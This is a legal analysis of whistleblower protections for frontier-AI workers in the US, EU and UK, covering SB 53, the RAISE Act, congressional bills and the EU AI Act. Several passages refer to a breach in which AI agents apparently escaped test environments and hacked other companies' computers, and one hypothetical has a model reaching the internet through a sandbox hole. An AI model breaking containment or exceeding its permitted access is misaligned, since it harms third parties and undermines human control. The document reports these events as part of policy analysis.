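New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53 but stricter in places, because companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and must write more detailed safety frameworks. It does not appear to contain a whistleblower section, but it should still help whistleblowers because section 740 already protects reports of illegal conduct and the RAISE Act will make more conduct illegal.

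### Investors and public money

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. Employees who suffer retaliation have 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The Act applies to listed companies and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, so it has long covered staff at Google and Meta.

Share listings extended this protection to two more frontier developers in 2026. xAI's staff gained it through the listing of their parent company, SpaceX, and Anthropic's staff gained it when Anthropic listed in November (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). OpenAI is still privately held and is the only one of the five leading companies whose staff lack this protection. The protection probably begins only when the registration of a company's shares takes effect, so an Anthropic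 employee who questioned the prospectus soon after the company filed it on 26 October (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*) would have had to rely on another law.

A stock market listing also gives employees more to report. Listed companies must regularly describe their business and its risks to investors, and an employee could report a false description of safety testing. But a company that candidly tells investors its model is dangerous has not defrauded them, so Sarbanes-Oxley does not help an employee who thinks the model should never have been released.

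The Dodd-Frank Act also applies to private companies, because they can deceive the people who buy their shares. But it protects only people who have already reported to the SEC in writing. An OpenAI engineer who tells only a manager about a false statement to investors therefore has no protection under Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley, though section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would still apply.

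Dodd-Frank doubles the lost pay that a dismissed whistleblower can recover. At an AI company, the amount depends on whether a court counts equity as pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Doubling a year of that pay gives about $1.1 million with equity and $480,000 to $620,000 without it. Ganz and Koch think case law makes it likely that employees can recover lost equity, but the statutes do not say so.

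The False Claims Act applies when a company defrauds the federal government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a company falsely certified safety tests to get paid under such a contract, an employee could file a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf and claim a share of any money recovered. The false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay. If the contract does not mention testing, a shortened test would be hard to present as fraud.

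The laws that protect federal contractors' employees get less attention but could reach further. They cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as well as illegality and gross mismanagement on a federal contract. The danger test is close to New York's but applies nationwide. It does not expressly require the danger to come from the federal contract. A company would surely argue that it must, and a court might hesitate to apply a law about public contracts to the launch of a consumer chatbot.

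### Three disclosures compared

Suppose four people learn the same facts about a large frontier developer: a safety engineer and a salesperson in its California office, an employee in New York, and a freelance tester in California. The table omits the federal contractor laws because their reach is uncertain.

| What they report to a permitted authority | Safety engineer, California | Salesperson, California | Employee, New York | Freelance tester, California |
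|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement to investors | Protected | Protected | Protected | Perhaps, under federal law |
| A skipped test that breaks the published safety framework | Protected | Protected | Probably protected, more clearly from 2027 | Probably not protected |
| A lawful but dangerous release | Protected only above SB 53's threshold | Not protected | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |

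Employees who report the false statement have the widest protection. Telling investors that the four-week test was complete may be securities fraud, and section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports it. The company might argue that nineteen missing days of testing would not matter to investors. That could defeat a fraud case, but the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken. In California the safest first step is a written report to the SEC, because it secures Dodd-Frank's protection and keeps the state's.

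SB 53 has changed the case of the skipped test most, even for people outside the group it covers. The Act requires large frontier developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, so a developer that skips a test its framework requires is now breaking the law. As Kodama and Chen point out, this means any employee in California can report the breach under section 1102.5. A salesperson who sees the manager's message about the launch date has the same protection as the engineer who built the test.

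The strength of the engineer's case depends on where the company made its promise. If the four weeks appear in the framework, stopping after nine days is good evidence of a violation. If they appear only in a blog post, the engineer must argue that the company misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Before the launch, managers could also say they had only paused the test. At that stage, the engineer could instead refuse to approve release notes that call the testing complete. Section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

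Suppose the company runs all 28 days and finds that the model gives amateurs real help with a nerve agent. It publishes the result honestly and releases the model with safeguards that its framework allows but its own testers consider weak. Nobody has broken a law. The safety engineer can report the danger under SB 53 if an attack could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The salesperson cannot use SB 53, and section 1102.5 does not apply without a violation. If the model instead helps with conventional explosives, even the safety engineer has no protection in California. The New York employee could report either danger.

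The most obvious gap is that neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers contractors, whom AI companies often use to attack and test their models. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee, but a tester hired for three weeks has little chance.

Outside evaluators are in a similar position. Ganz and Koch report that legislators removed protection for them from SB 53 at the last minute and that a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from taking its concerns to a regulator. Even if the law protects individual testers from being fired by the evaluator, it does not stop the AI company from ending the evaluator's contract.

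Former staff have no job to lose, but they may hold shares that they can sell only with the company's cooperation. New York's section 740 expressly covers former employees. California's laws refer to an "employee", which leaves it unclear whether someone who reports a danger after leaving could sue over exclusion from the next share sale. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the False Claims Act protects people from retaliation after they leave. An engineer who plans to resign would usually have a stronger claim if they reported before leaving.

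## Judging the bills before the US Congress

A federal law could protect people whom California law does not cover, such as a freelance tester or a salesperson who reports a danger that breaks no law. Members of Congress proposed three measures in 2025 and 2026: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate amendment that would have added very similar protections to the annual defence bill, and one section of a much larger House draft, the Great American AI Act. None had become law by early December 2026.

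### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the Act on 15 May 2025 with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security; or
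- a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

The danger provision matters most for AI safety, because it can apply when nobody has broken a law. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of casualties.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays a person for work, so it would apply to a ten-person start-up and to a hospital that uses AI, as well as to frontier developers.

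Outside the company, people could report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, but disclosures to journalists would not be protected. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone "working for the employer" who they reasonably believe can investigate or act. A board member can act, but a company might argue that an outside director does not work for it. Congress could settle this by adding the word "director", which would help anyone in the position Leopold Aschenbrenner describes.

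Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that already applies to airline workers. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the person could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury trial. That option would be an improvement for anyone facing a delay like the one in John Barnett's complaint against Boeing.

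The bill allows up to six years for a court claim, and in no case more than ten, but an employee must first complain to the department. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint. Because it uses the procedure for airline workers, their 90-day limit would probably apply, so an employee who waited a year to complain might lose the chance to go to court.

An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into arbitration first. But the bill does not directly forbid companies from writing confidentiality agreements that discourage reporting. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend adding such a ban, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17.

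### The amendment and the House draft

Grassley and Coons drafted the amendment to the defence bill in June 2026. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in the original 2025 bill. They also praise it for covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but that bill already did both. The amendment was attractive mainly because Congress passes a defence bill every year and rarely passes a stand-alone bill on AI.

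The Great American AI Act is much broader than Grassley's bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its whistleblower section offers employees and contractors almost the same remedies as Grassley's bill, but it appears to protect fewer reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it covers people who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law". If that is all it covers, it would not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. MeriTalk named Obernolte as one of two leaders of the House version of Grassley's bill, so he surely knows the alternative.

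The draft would, however, add to the federal AI rules that a company could break. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as SB 53 requires in California. An engineer in Texas could then report a skipped safety test as a federal violation.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presents the draft as raising the leading state whistleblower protections to national standards and leaving general workplace laws in place. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code and section 740 in New York should therefore be safe. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger is less secure, because a court could treat it either as a workplace protection or as part of a law on AI development. If the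 draft overrode that protection, a safety engineer in California who warned of a danger that broke no law could have less protection than before.

### Where the proposals stand

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, although he chairs the Judiciary Committee. Only one of the 23 members of the committee considering the bill had cosponsored it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed no committee activity by July. If the bill has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

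The amendment's fate is harder to establish. Grassley and Coons submitted it on 24 June 2026 as Senate amendment 6115, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists it as "ordered to lie on the table". For a newly submitted amendment, that phrase means senators had not rejected it and could call it up later.

But the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its version of the defence bill eight days earlier. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on that version and the one the House passed in July. The whistleblower protections could have reached the negotiated text only if the House had passed similar language or the negotiators had added it. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a pilot programme on data security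 for AI systems but no whistleblower section. The protections could be elsewhere, for example in the division headed "Other Matters", so it is unconfirmed whether they survived. Anyone considering a disclosure would need to check the enacted law before relying on them.

Obernolte and Trahan published their draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Axios noted when the draft came out that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who had helped release the draft, pressed for a September committee session on a "FRONTIER Act". *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*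 (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted to add language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face breach. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September.

### A warning before a model breaks out

Sayidali and colleagues test the proposals against the Hugging Face breach by imagining an employee who foresaw it and warned the government. Suppose a security engineer discovers that the model could reach the internet through a hole in the environment for next week's hacking test. The engineer tells a manager, who says the test cannot wait. The engineer then warns a federal agency, and the company fires the engineer.

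The provision in Grassley's bill that seems most relevant, on security lapses, covers only the risk that a person will acquire the technology. A model that breaks into another company's computers has not necessarily been stolen. There is probably no violation of federal law yet either, because the test has not started.

The engineer would therefore rely on the danger provision. The danger is specific because the engineer can point to a particular hole and test, and it is substantial if the model is good at hacking. The manager's reply is evidence that the company failed to respond to the danger. If the engineer had gone to the agency without telling anyone at the company, there might have been no such failure, so in practice the bill favors people who raise a danger internally first.

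The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is probably the federal body best able to understand the warning, but its guidelines are voluntary, and a company could argue that it is not a "regulatory" agency. The engineer could avoid that argument by sending the same warning to a member of Congress.

The amendment would probably give the same result. Under the House draft, the engineer would need to show a violation, so the outcome would depend on what the company's published framework promises.

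| Situation | Grassley's bill, and probably the amendment | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| The company postpones the test until it has closed the hole | Doubtful, because the company responded | Probably not protected |
| The company goes ahead, and its framework does not promise isolated testing | Protected | Probably not protected |
| The company goes ahead, and its framework promises isolated testing | Protected | Protected |
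| The model breaks out, and the company misses the draft's deadline for reporting it | Probably protected | Protected |

The House draft is more useful after an accident than before one. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a missed deadline is easy to prove. Grassley's bill is much better for warnings that might prevent an accident. It protects internal reports, so it would probably have covered the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the breach.

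### What supporters would change

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass Grassley's bill, but without the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law uses them, and the bill does not define them. A company could claim that almost any response, however superficial, was appropriate. Gitau and colleagues also argue that the words would make whistleblowers prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. That seems too pessimistic, because the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the company failed to respond appropriately. Deleting the words would still improve the bill, because the security engineer would not have to argue about what the manager's reply meant.

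Gitau and colleagues are also concerned about the staff of independent evaluators. Neither existing law nor the bill would protect them from a developer that cut off their access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's contractors. But the employees in that case were suing their own employer, so the ruling offers little help against a developer that retaliates against another organization's staff.

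Developers could reasonably reply that they must be free to replace a poor evaluator, and that a strict rule might lead them to give fewer outsiders access. These concerns do not justify leaving evaluators without protection. Congress could let a developer end an evaluator's arrangement for any reason except a protected report, as it already does for employers.

The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although states have written most of the AI rules that American companies must follow. The engineer whose company stopped its biological weapons test after nine days might have clear evidence of a breach of SB 53, but under Grassley's bill would have to present it as a danger or as a violation of some federal law. One objection to including state law is that federal judges would have to interpret AI statutes from many states. Gitau and colleagues answer that the federal Whistleblower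 Protection Act, which covers government employees, already protects reports of a violation of "any law", and they would include only state laws on AI. Including them would help most in states without a strong whistleblower law of their own.

Finally, the bill contains no fine for retaliation, so a company would pay only what it owed the employee. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. By comparison, twice an Anthropic engineer's median annual pay is about $1.1 million, including equity, which a court might not count as pay. The House draft has the same weakness. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches of its transparency rules, but its summary lists none for retaliation.

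The proposed $50 million penalty is a maximum, and the Department of Labor could set a much lower one, though a company could fairly call $50 million excessive for one manager's bad decision. Gitau and colleagues also want criminal penalties, including up to five years in prison for retaliating against someone who disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Criminal penalties go too far for a law whose central terms courts have not yet applied to AI. A rule that back pay includes lost equity would be more useful to most employees and less controversial.

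### What employers could object to

Employers might object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague, because safety staff at AI companies discuss possible dangers every day and a manager may not be able to tell which of their messages the law protects. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the phrase for decades and that courts do not require a catastrophe. But federal employees have often used it for familiar hazards, while judging the danger from an untested model is partly a matter of prediction. The uncertainty should still matter little to a careful employer, because the bill does not punish a company for the danger itself, and a manager who never punishes staff for raising concerns does not need to know exactly which concerns qualify.

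A better objection concerns security. The bill would let an employee take details of an unreleased model to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, without requiring the recipient to keep them secret. It protects only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse an illegal disclosure of classified information, but that limit might also weaken its protection for the employee. The federal trade secret immunity may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so a company could argue that an employee who revealed a trade secret in such a report had not acted lawfully. Congress could solve both problems by creating a secure government channel for AI reports, as Bullock and Arnold suggest, and extending the trade secret immunity to everything reported through it.

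The security objection is also a good reason to be careful with another proposal from Gitau and colleagues, which would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. A safer rule would protect the warning but not technical details such as the exact location of the security hole.

The last worry is cost, since a small firm could spend a lot defending a weak claim from someone it had dismissed for poor work. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises them to consider how the House draft would affect their treatment of workers who raise AI concerns. Grassley's bill would apply even more widely, because it covers any business that uses AI. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites earlier laws for nuclear and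 airline workers as precedents, but each of those laws covers a single industry.

An employer could defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed the person anyway. If it had not retaliated, it would owe no back pay, but it would still have to pay its lawyers. Congress could reduce these legal costs by exempting small firms that only use AI, without weakening the protection for anyone who builds or tests frontier models.

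## Reporting in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law already contains several protections that campaigners want Congress to add. For example, it covers the staff of outside evaluators and can protect an employee who goes to the press. The United Kingdom left the EU and kept its own, older law, so a Google DeepMind engineer in London has different rights from a colleague in Paris.

### Whom the EU Directive covers

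The main EU law is the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). It sets minimum standards that member countries write into their own laws, so an engineer in Paris would sue under French law. Koivula and Koch report in their guide for AI insiders that every member country had passed such a law by July 2025. But in 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several of these laws fell short of the directive, including on retaliation.

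The Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, job applicants, former staff, non-executive directors and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects the organisations they work for. If someone who works for an evaluator reports an AI company, the company may not retaliate by cancelling the evaluator's contract. Grassley's bill in the US Senate would not give the evaluator this protection.

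The report must concern a breach of EU law in a field the Directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection or network security. A company can commit a breach by obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A danger that involves no breach falls outside the Directive, but countries may still protect people who report one. French law, for example, also protects people who report a threat to the general interest.

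To be protected, whistleblowers must have had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and within the Directive's scope. They keep their protection if they turn out to be wrong, but they can face penalties for knowingly reporting false information.

### How quickly somebody must answer

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must tell the person who made the report what they have done or plan to do, and why. OpenAI's policy is faster for misconduct but sets no deadline for reviewing an AI safety concern. For its staff in the EU, the three-month limit would apply whenever the safety concern also involves a breach of EU law.

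Employees can report directly to the authority their country has chosen to receive reports, without using the company's channel first. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Each country can decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Employees who report anonymously are still protected if they are later identified.

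### Going public under the Directive

The Directive protects someone who goes public in two situations. In the first, the person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. Koivula and Koch describe this condition as having reported "internally or externally", but the Directive's text is stricter. An employee who has reported only to the company does not meet the condition, however long the company stays silent.

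This route is too slow for the engineer whose managers stopped a four-week biological weapons test after nine days. The launch was ten days away, so the model would have been on the market for more than eleven weeks before an authority's three-month deadline.

In the second situation, the person can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may" be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for example because the damage could not be undone. They can also do so if they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would be unsafe or pointless, for example because the authority might be colluding with the company or somebody might be about to destroy the evidence. Koivula and Koch warn that countries have written these rules into law differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort.

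Someone who meets the Directive's conditions does not violate a confidentiality agreement or trade secret law if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive these rights, including an advance arbitration agreement. The Directive also protects the person from liability for how they obtained the evidence, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Photographing a screen with a personal phone, as Koivula and Koch suggest, is much less risky in Paris than in San Francisco.

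The Directive also reverses the burden of proof. An employee who goes to court only has to show that they made a report or a public disclosure and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". The reversal matters most when the employer's reasons are in private messages that the employee has never seen.

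### Article 87 and the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, some breaches already counted as product safety or privacy violations, which the Directive covers, but the Commission said that protection would not apply automatically.

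Later amendments did not move the date. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. It did not change Article 87, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that dates the amendments do not mention stay the same. The delay does reduce what people can report, because a recruitment system, for example, does not yet have to meet the high-risk rules. It affects staff at frontier developers less, because the duties on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

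A bigger gap concerns models that nobody outside the company can use yet. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the law protects employees who report a danger that comes only from a company's internal use of a model.

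The gap matters for incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, and says lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A whistleblower could argue that this phrase includes a test that reached another company's servers, though it seems to mean planned trials.

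This uncertainty may help the whistleblower, who needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covers the report. A company would struggle to show that this belief is unreasonable if specialist lawyers share it.

The engineer with the shortened test has an easier case, because the model is about to go on sale. The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur" as well as those that have happened, so the engineer can report that the company is about to release a model without the risk assessment the Act requires.

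### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of an AI system that the Office supervises. They can report breaches of the Act or other harmful practices, attach documents and write in any official EU language.

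Whistleblowers can stay anonymous when they use the tool, which gives them a secure inbox where they can answer questions and follow their case. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI helped draft the tool's policies, so its praise is not independent, and it says it cannot verify the protections in practice. Even an anonymous report can identify its author if it contains facts that only a few people knew.

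According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Seven working days take at least nine calendar days, so the engineer might receive the confirmation the day before the launch. The Office would not have to say whether the case was within its powers until more than a week after the launch. It could act faster, but it has little enforcement experience. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal questions on 24 August.

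The Office runs a separate complaints tool that an insider could easily choose by mistake. Anyone can use it, but complaints are not anonymous, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

Employees outside the EU can also use the whistleblower tool, but AIWI warns that they get no EU protection against retaliation. A Californian who uses it also lacks trade secret immunity, because the American immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, not to officials in Brussels. If the evidence also shows that the company misled shareholders, AIWI suggests that the employee might gain protection by reporting separately to the SEC.

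### What the Code of Practice asks

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, while Meta refused and must show that it complies in some other way. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories promise to:

- tell their workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year and make it readily available to them; and
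- not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about "systemic risks" from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it.

The Code suggests that companies publish the policy on their websites but does not require it. xAI, which keeps its policy private, can therefore comply by making the policy available to its staff.

The second promise is in one way broader than the Directive, because it covers risks as well as breaches of law. It also protects any "person", which should include a freelance tester. But the companies did not make this promise to their employees, and a dismissed engineer probably could not sue over it. The EU's July 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". The engineer's best hope is that the AI Office treats retaliation as a sign that the company is not complying with the Act.

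The Code is more useful as evidence. It recommends giving a model's evaluators at least twenty business days, or four weeks, of access before release. Nine days include at most seven business days. Even if the company had never promised a four-week test, the engineer could cite that recommendation as a reasonable ground for believing that the assessment was inadequate.

### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

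Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its safety staff rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects employees, agency staff and many contractors from their first day at work, but generally not job applicants or genuinely self-employed people.

The worker must first make a "qualifying disclosure". This means disclosing information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The most relevant to AI are:

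- a crime or a breach of a legal obligation;
- a danger to anyone's health or safety; and
- the deliberate concealment of either.

Under UK law, the legal obligation can come from another country's law. A DeepMind engineer in London can therefore report that Google has broken SB 53 by ignoring its own published safety framework, or that it is breaching the EU's AI Act. California's section 1102.5 is narrower and covers only breaches of American law.

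The danger category does not require a breach of any law, but the danger must already exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about future breaches of legal duties, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. An employer could argue that a 1% chance of a biological attack fails that test. The engineer who reported the risk could answer that releasing an untested model endangers people immediately, even if no attack follows. That is a sensible reading of "endangered", but a whistleblower who can also point to a broken legal duty would have a stronger case.

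The conditions for protection become stricter as the disclosure moves further from the employer. A worker who tells the employer or a lawyer need only make a qualifying disclosure. "Prescribed persons" are regulators and other bodies on a list approved by ministers. A worker who tells one of them must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter is within that body's remit. The list includes the Information Commissioner, for misuse of personal data, and Members of Parliament, for any matter that one of the listed bodies covers.

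This list does not cover frontier AI well. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, would understand the engineer's evidence best, but it is a research body with no power to stop a release. An engineer should check whether ministers have added it to the list before reporting to it. The European AI Office is not a prescribed person, so a Londoner who uses its reporting tool has to meet the same conditions for legal protection as someone who talks to a newspaper.

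The law calls this "wider disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must satisfy at least one of the following:

- they have already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
- they reasonably believe that the employer would punish them for telling either; or
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and they reasonably believe that the employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

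Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is and what the employer did about any earlier report. If the problem is "exceptionally serious", the worker does not have to meet any of the three alternatives above, but the disclosure must still be reasonable.

A contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, even in a settlement with a departing employee. The rest of the contract remains in force. If OpenAI had used its old exit agreement in London, a former employee could still have disclosed evidence of a crime in the way the Act allows. The agreement's ban on criticism might still have applied to someone who simply called the company reckless, because that discloses no information.

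### One disclosure in Paris, London and San Francisco

Suppose the company has offices in all three cities, and an engineer in each has the same evidence. Ten days before the launch, each gives a journalist the test plan and the manager's message about the launch date, but leaves out anything that would help someone build a weapon. Each had told a manager about the problem a week earlier and heard nothing.

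| When the engineer goes to the journalist | Paris | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without telling anyone first | Protected only with reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger, or to distrust the authorities | Protected if the engineer reasonably expected punishment for reporting or the problem is exceptionally serious, and going public was reasonable | Not protected |
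| After a week of silence from a manager | The same | Protected if going public was reasonable | Not protected |
| After an authority has missed its deadline without acting | Protected | Protected if going public was reasonable, which is now easier to show | Not protected |

In Paris, the week of silence makes no difference, because the engineer has not told an authority. The case depends on whether the shortened test "may" be an imminent danger. A biological attack would certainly be irreversible, but nothing alarming turned up in the first nine days, so a French court could decide either way. Reporting to the AI Office or a French authority that day would be much safer for the engineer and would also start the three-month period. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, supports whistleblowers, and Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a coalition of 30 civil society groups,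 offers them legal and psychological help.

The engineer probably has the best chance before the launch in London, because the report to the manager meets one of the conditions and the law sets no waiting period. The company would argue that a week was too short and that the engineer should have tried a senior executive or a regulator, and the engineer would reply that the launch was only ten days away. Selling the story would ruin the case, because the disclosure must not be for personal gain.

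In San Francisco, state law would protect the engineer for giving the same documents to the Attorney General, but not for giving them to a journalist. Federal law protects many government employees who go to the press, so Ganz and Koch overstate when they call legal protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US", but their claim is nearly true for private companies.

Going to a journalist in London would not help the California engineer either, because their rights depend mainly on where they work and which law governs their job.

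## Criticising an AI company in public

A San Francisco engineer who gives a journalist confidential test logs has no legal protection. If the engineer instead says publicly that the company rushes its safety tests, and reveals nothing confidential, the company has no contract to enforce unless the engineer has signed a non-disparagement agreement. The company could sue over a false statement of fact, but American courts generally do not treat an opinion, such as calling the company "reckless", as defamation.

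Current employees who criticise their company in public risk losing their jobs. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private employers, and most American technology staff work at will. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might protect someone who campaigns for a law to slow AI development, but it would help someone much less if they only called the company's tests inadequate.

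| Form | What the critic can lawfully reveal | How the company can answer | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Opinions and public facts; signatories can stay anonymous | Accept some demands, or wait for attention to fade | Pressure over contract terms in 2024, and a staff appeal to slow AI in 2026 |
| Resignation statement | Opinions, public facts and personal reasons for leaving | Dispute it, or agree and carry on | Huge audiences, but few changes that clearly resulted |
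| Article or interview | The same, though follow-up questions make it easier to reveal too much | Decline to comment, or give its own interview | Detail and qualifications that a short post leaves out |
| Testimony to legislators | Often more, if a subpoena compels the answers | Send its own witnesses | Public questioning of the companies |
| Criticism by serving staff | Opinions and public facts | Tolerate it, restrict it, or dismiss the critic | Support for former colleagues' claims, and probably some changes of company policy |

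Testimony differs most from the other forms because courts generally will not let a confidentiality agreement block answers that a valid subpoena compels. The engineer whose biological weapons test was shortened could tell legislators under subpoena that it ran for only nine days, but could not safely tell a newspaper. California and New York also protect employees who testify to a public body about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. New York counts elected local councils as public bodies.

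### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name.

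The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose those dangers, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might be causing the problem. Whistleblower laws did not help much because they focused on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. VentureBeat reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had joined OpenAI expecting it to invest more in safety research as its systems improved, and left when it did not.

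The letter called on companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
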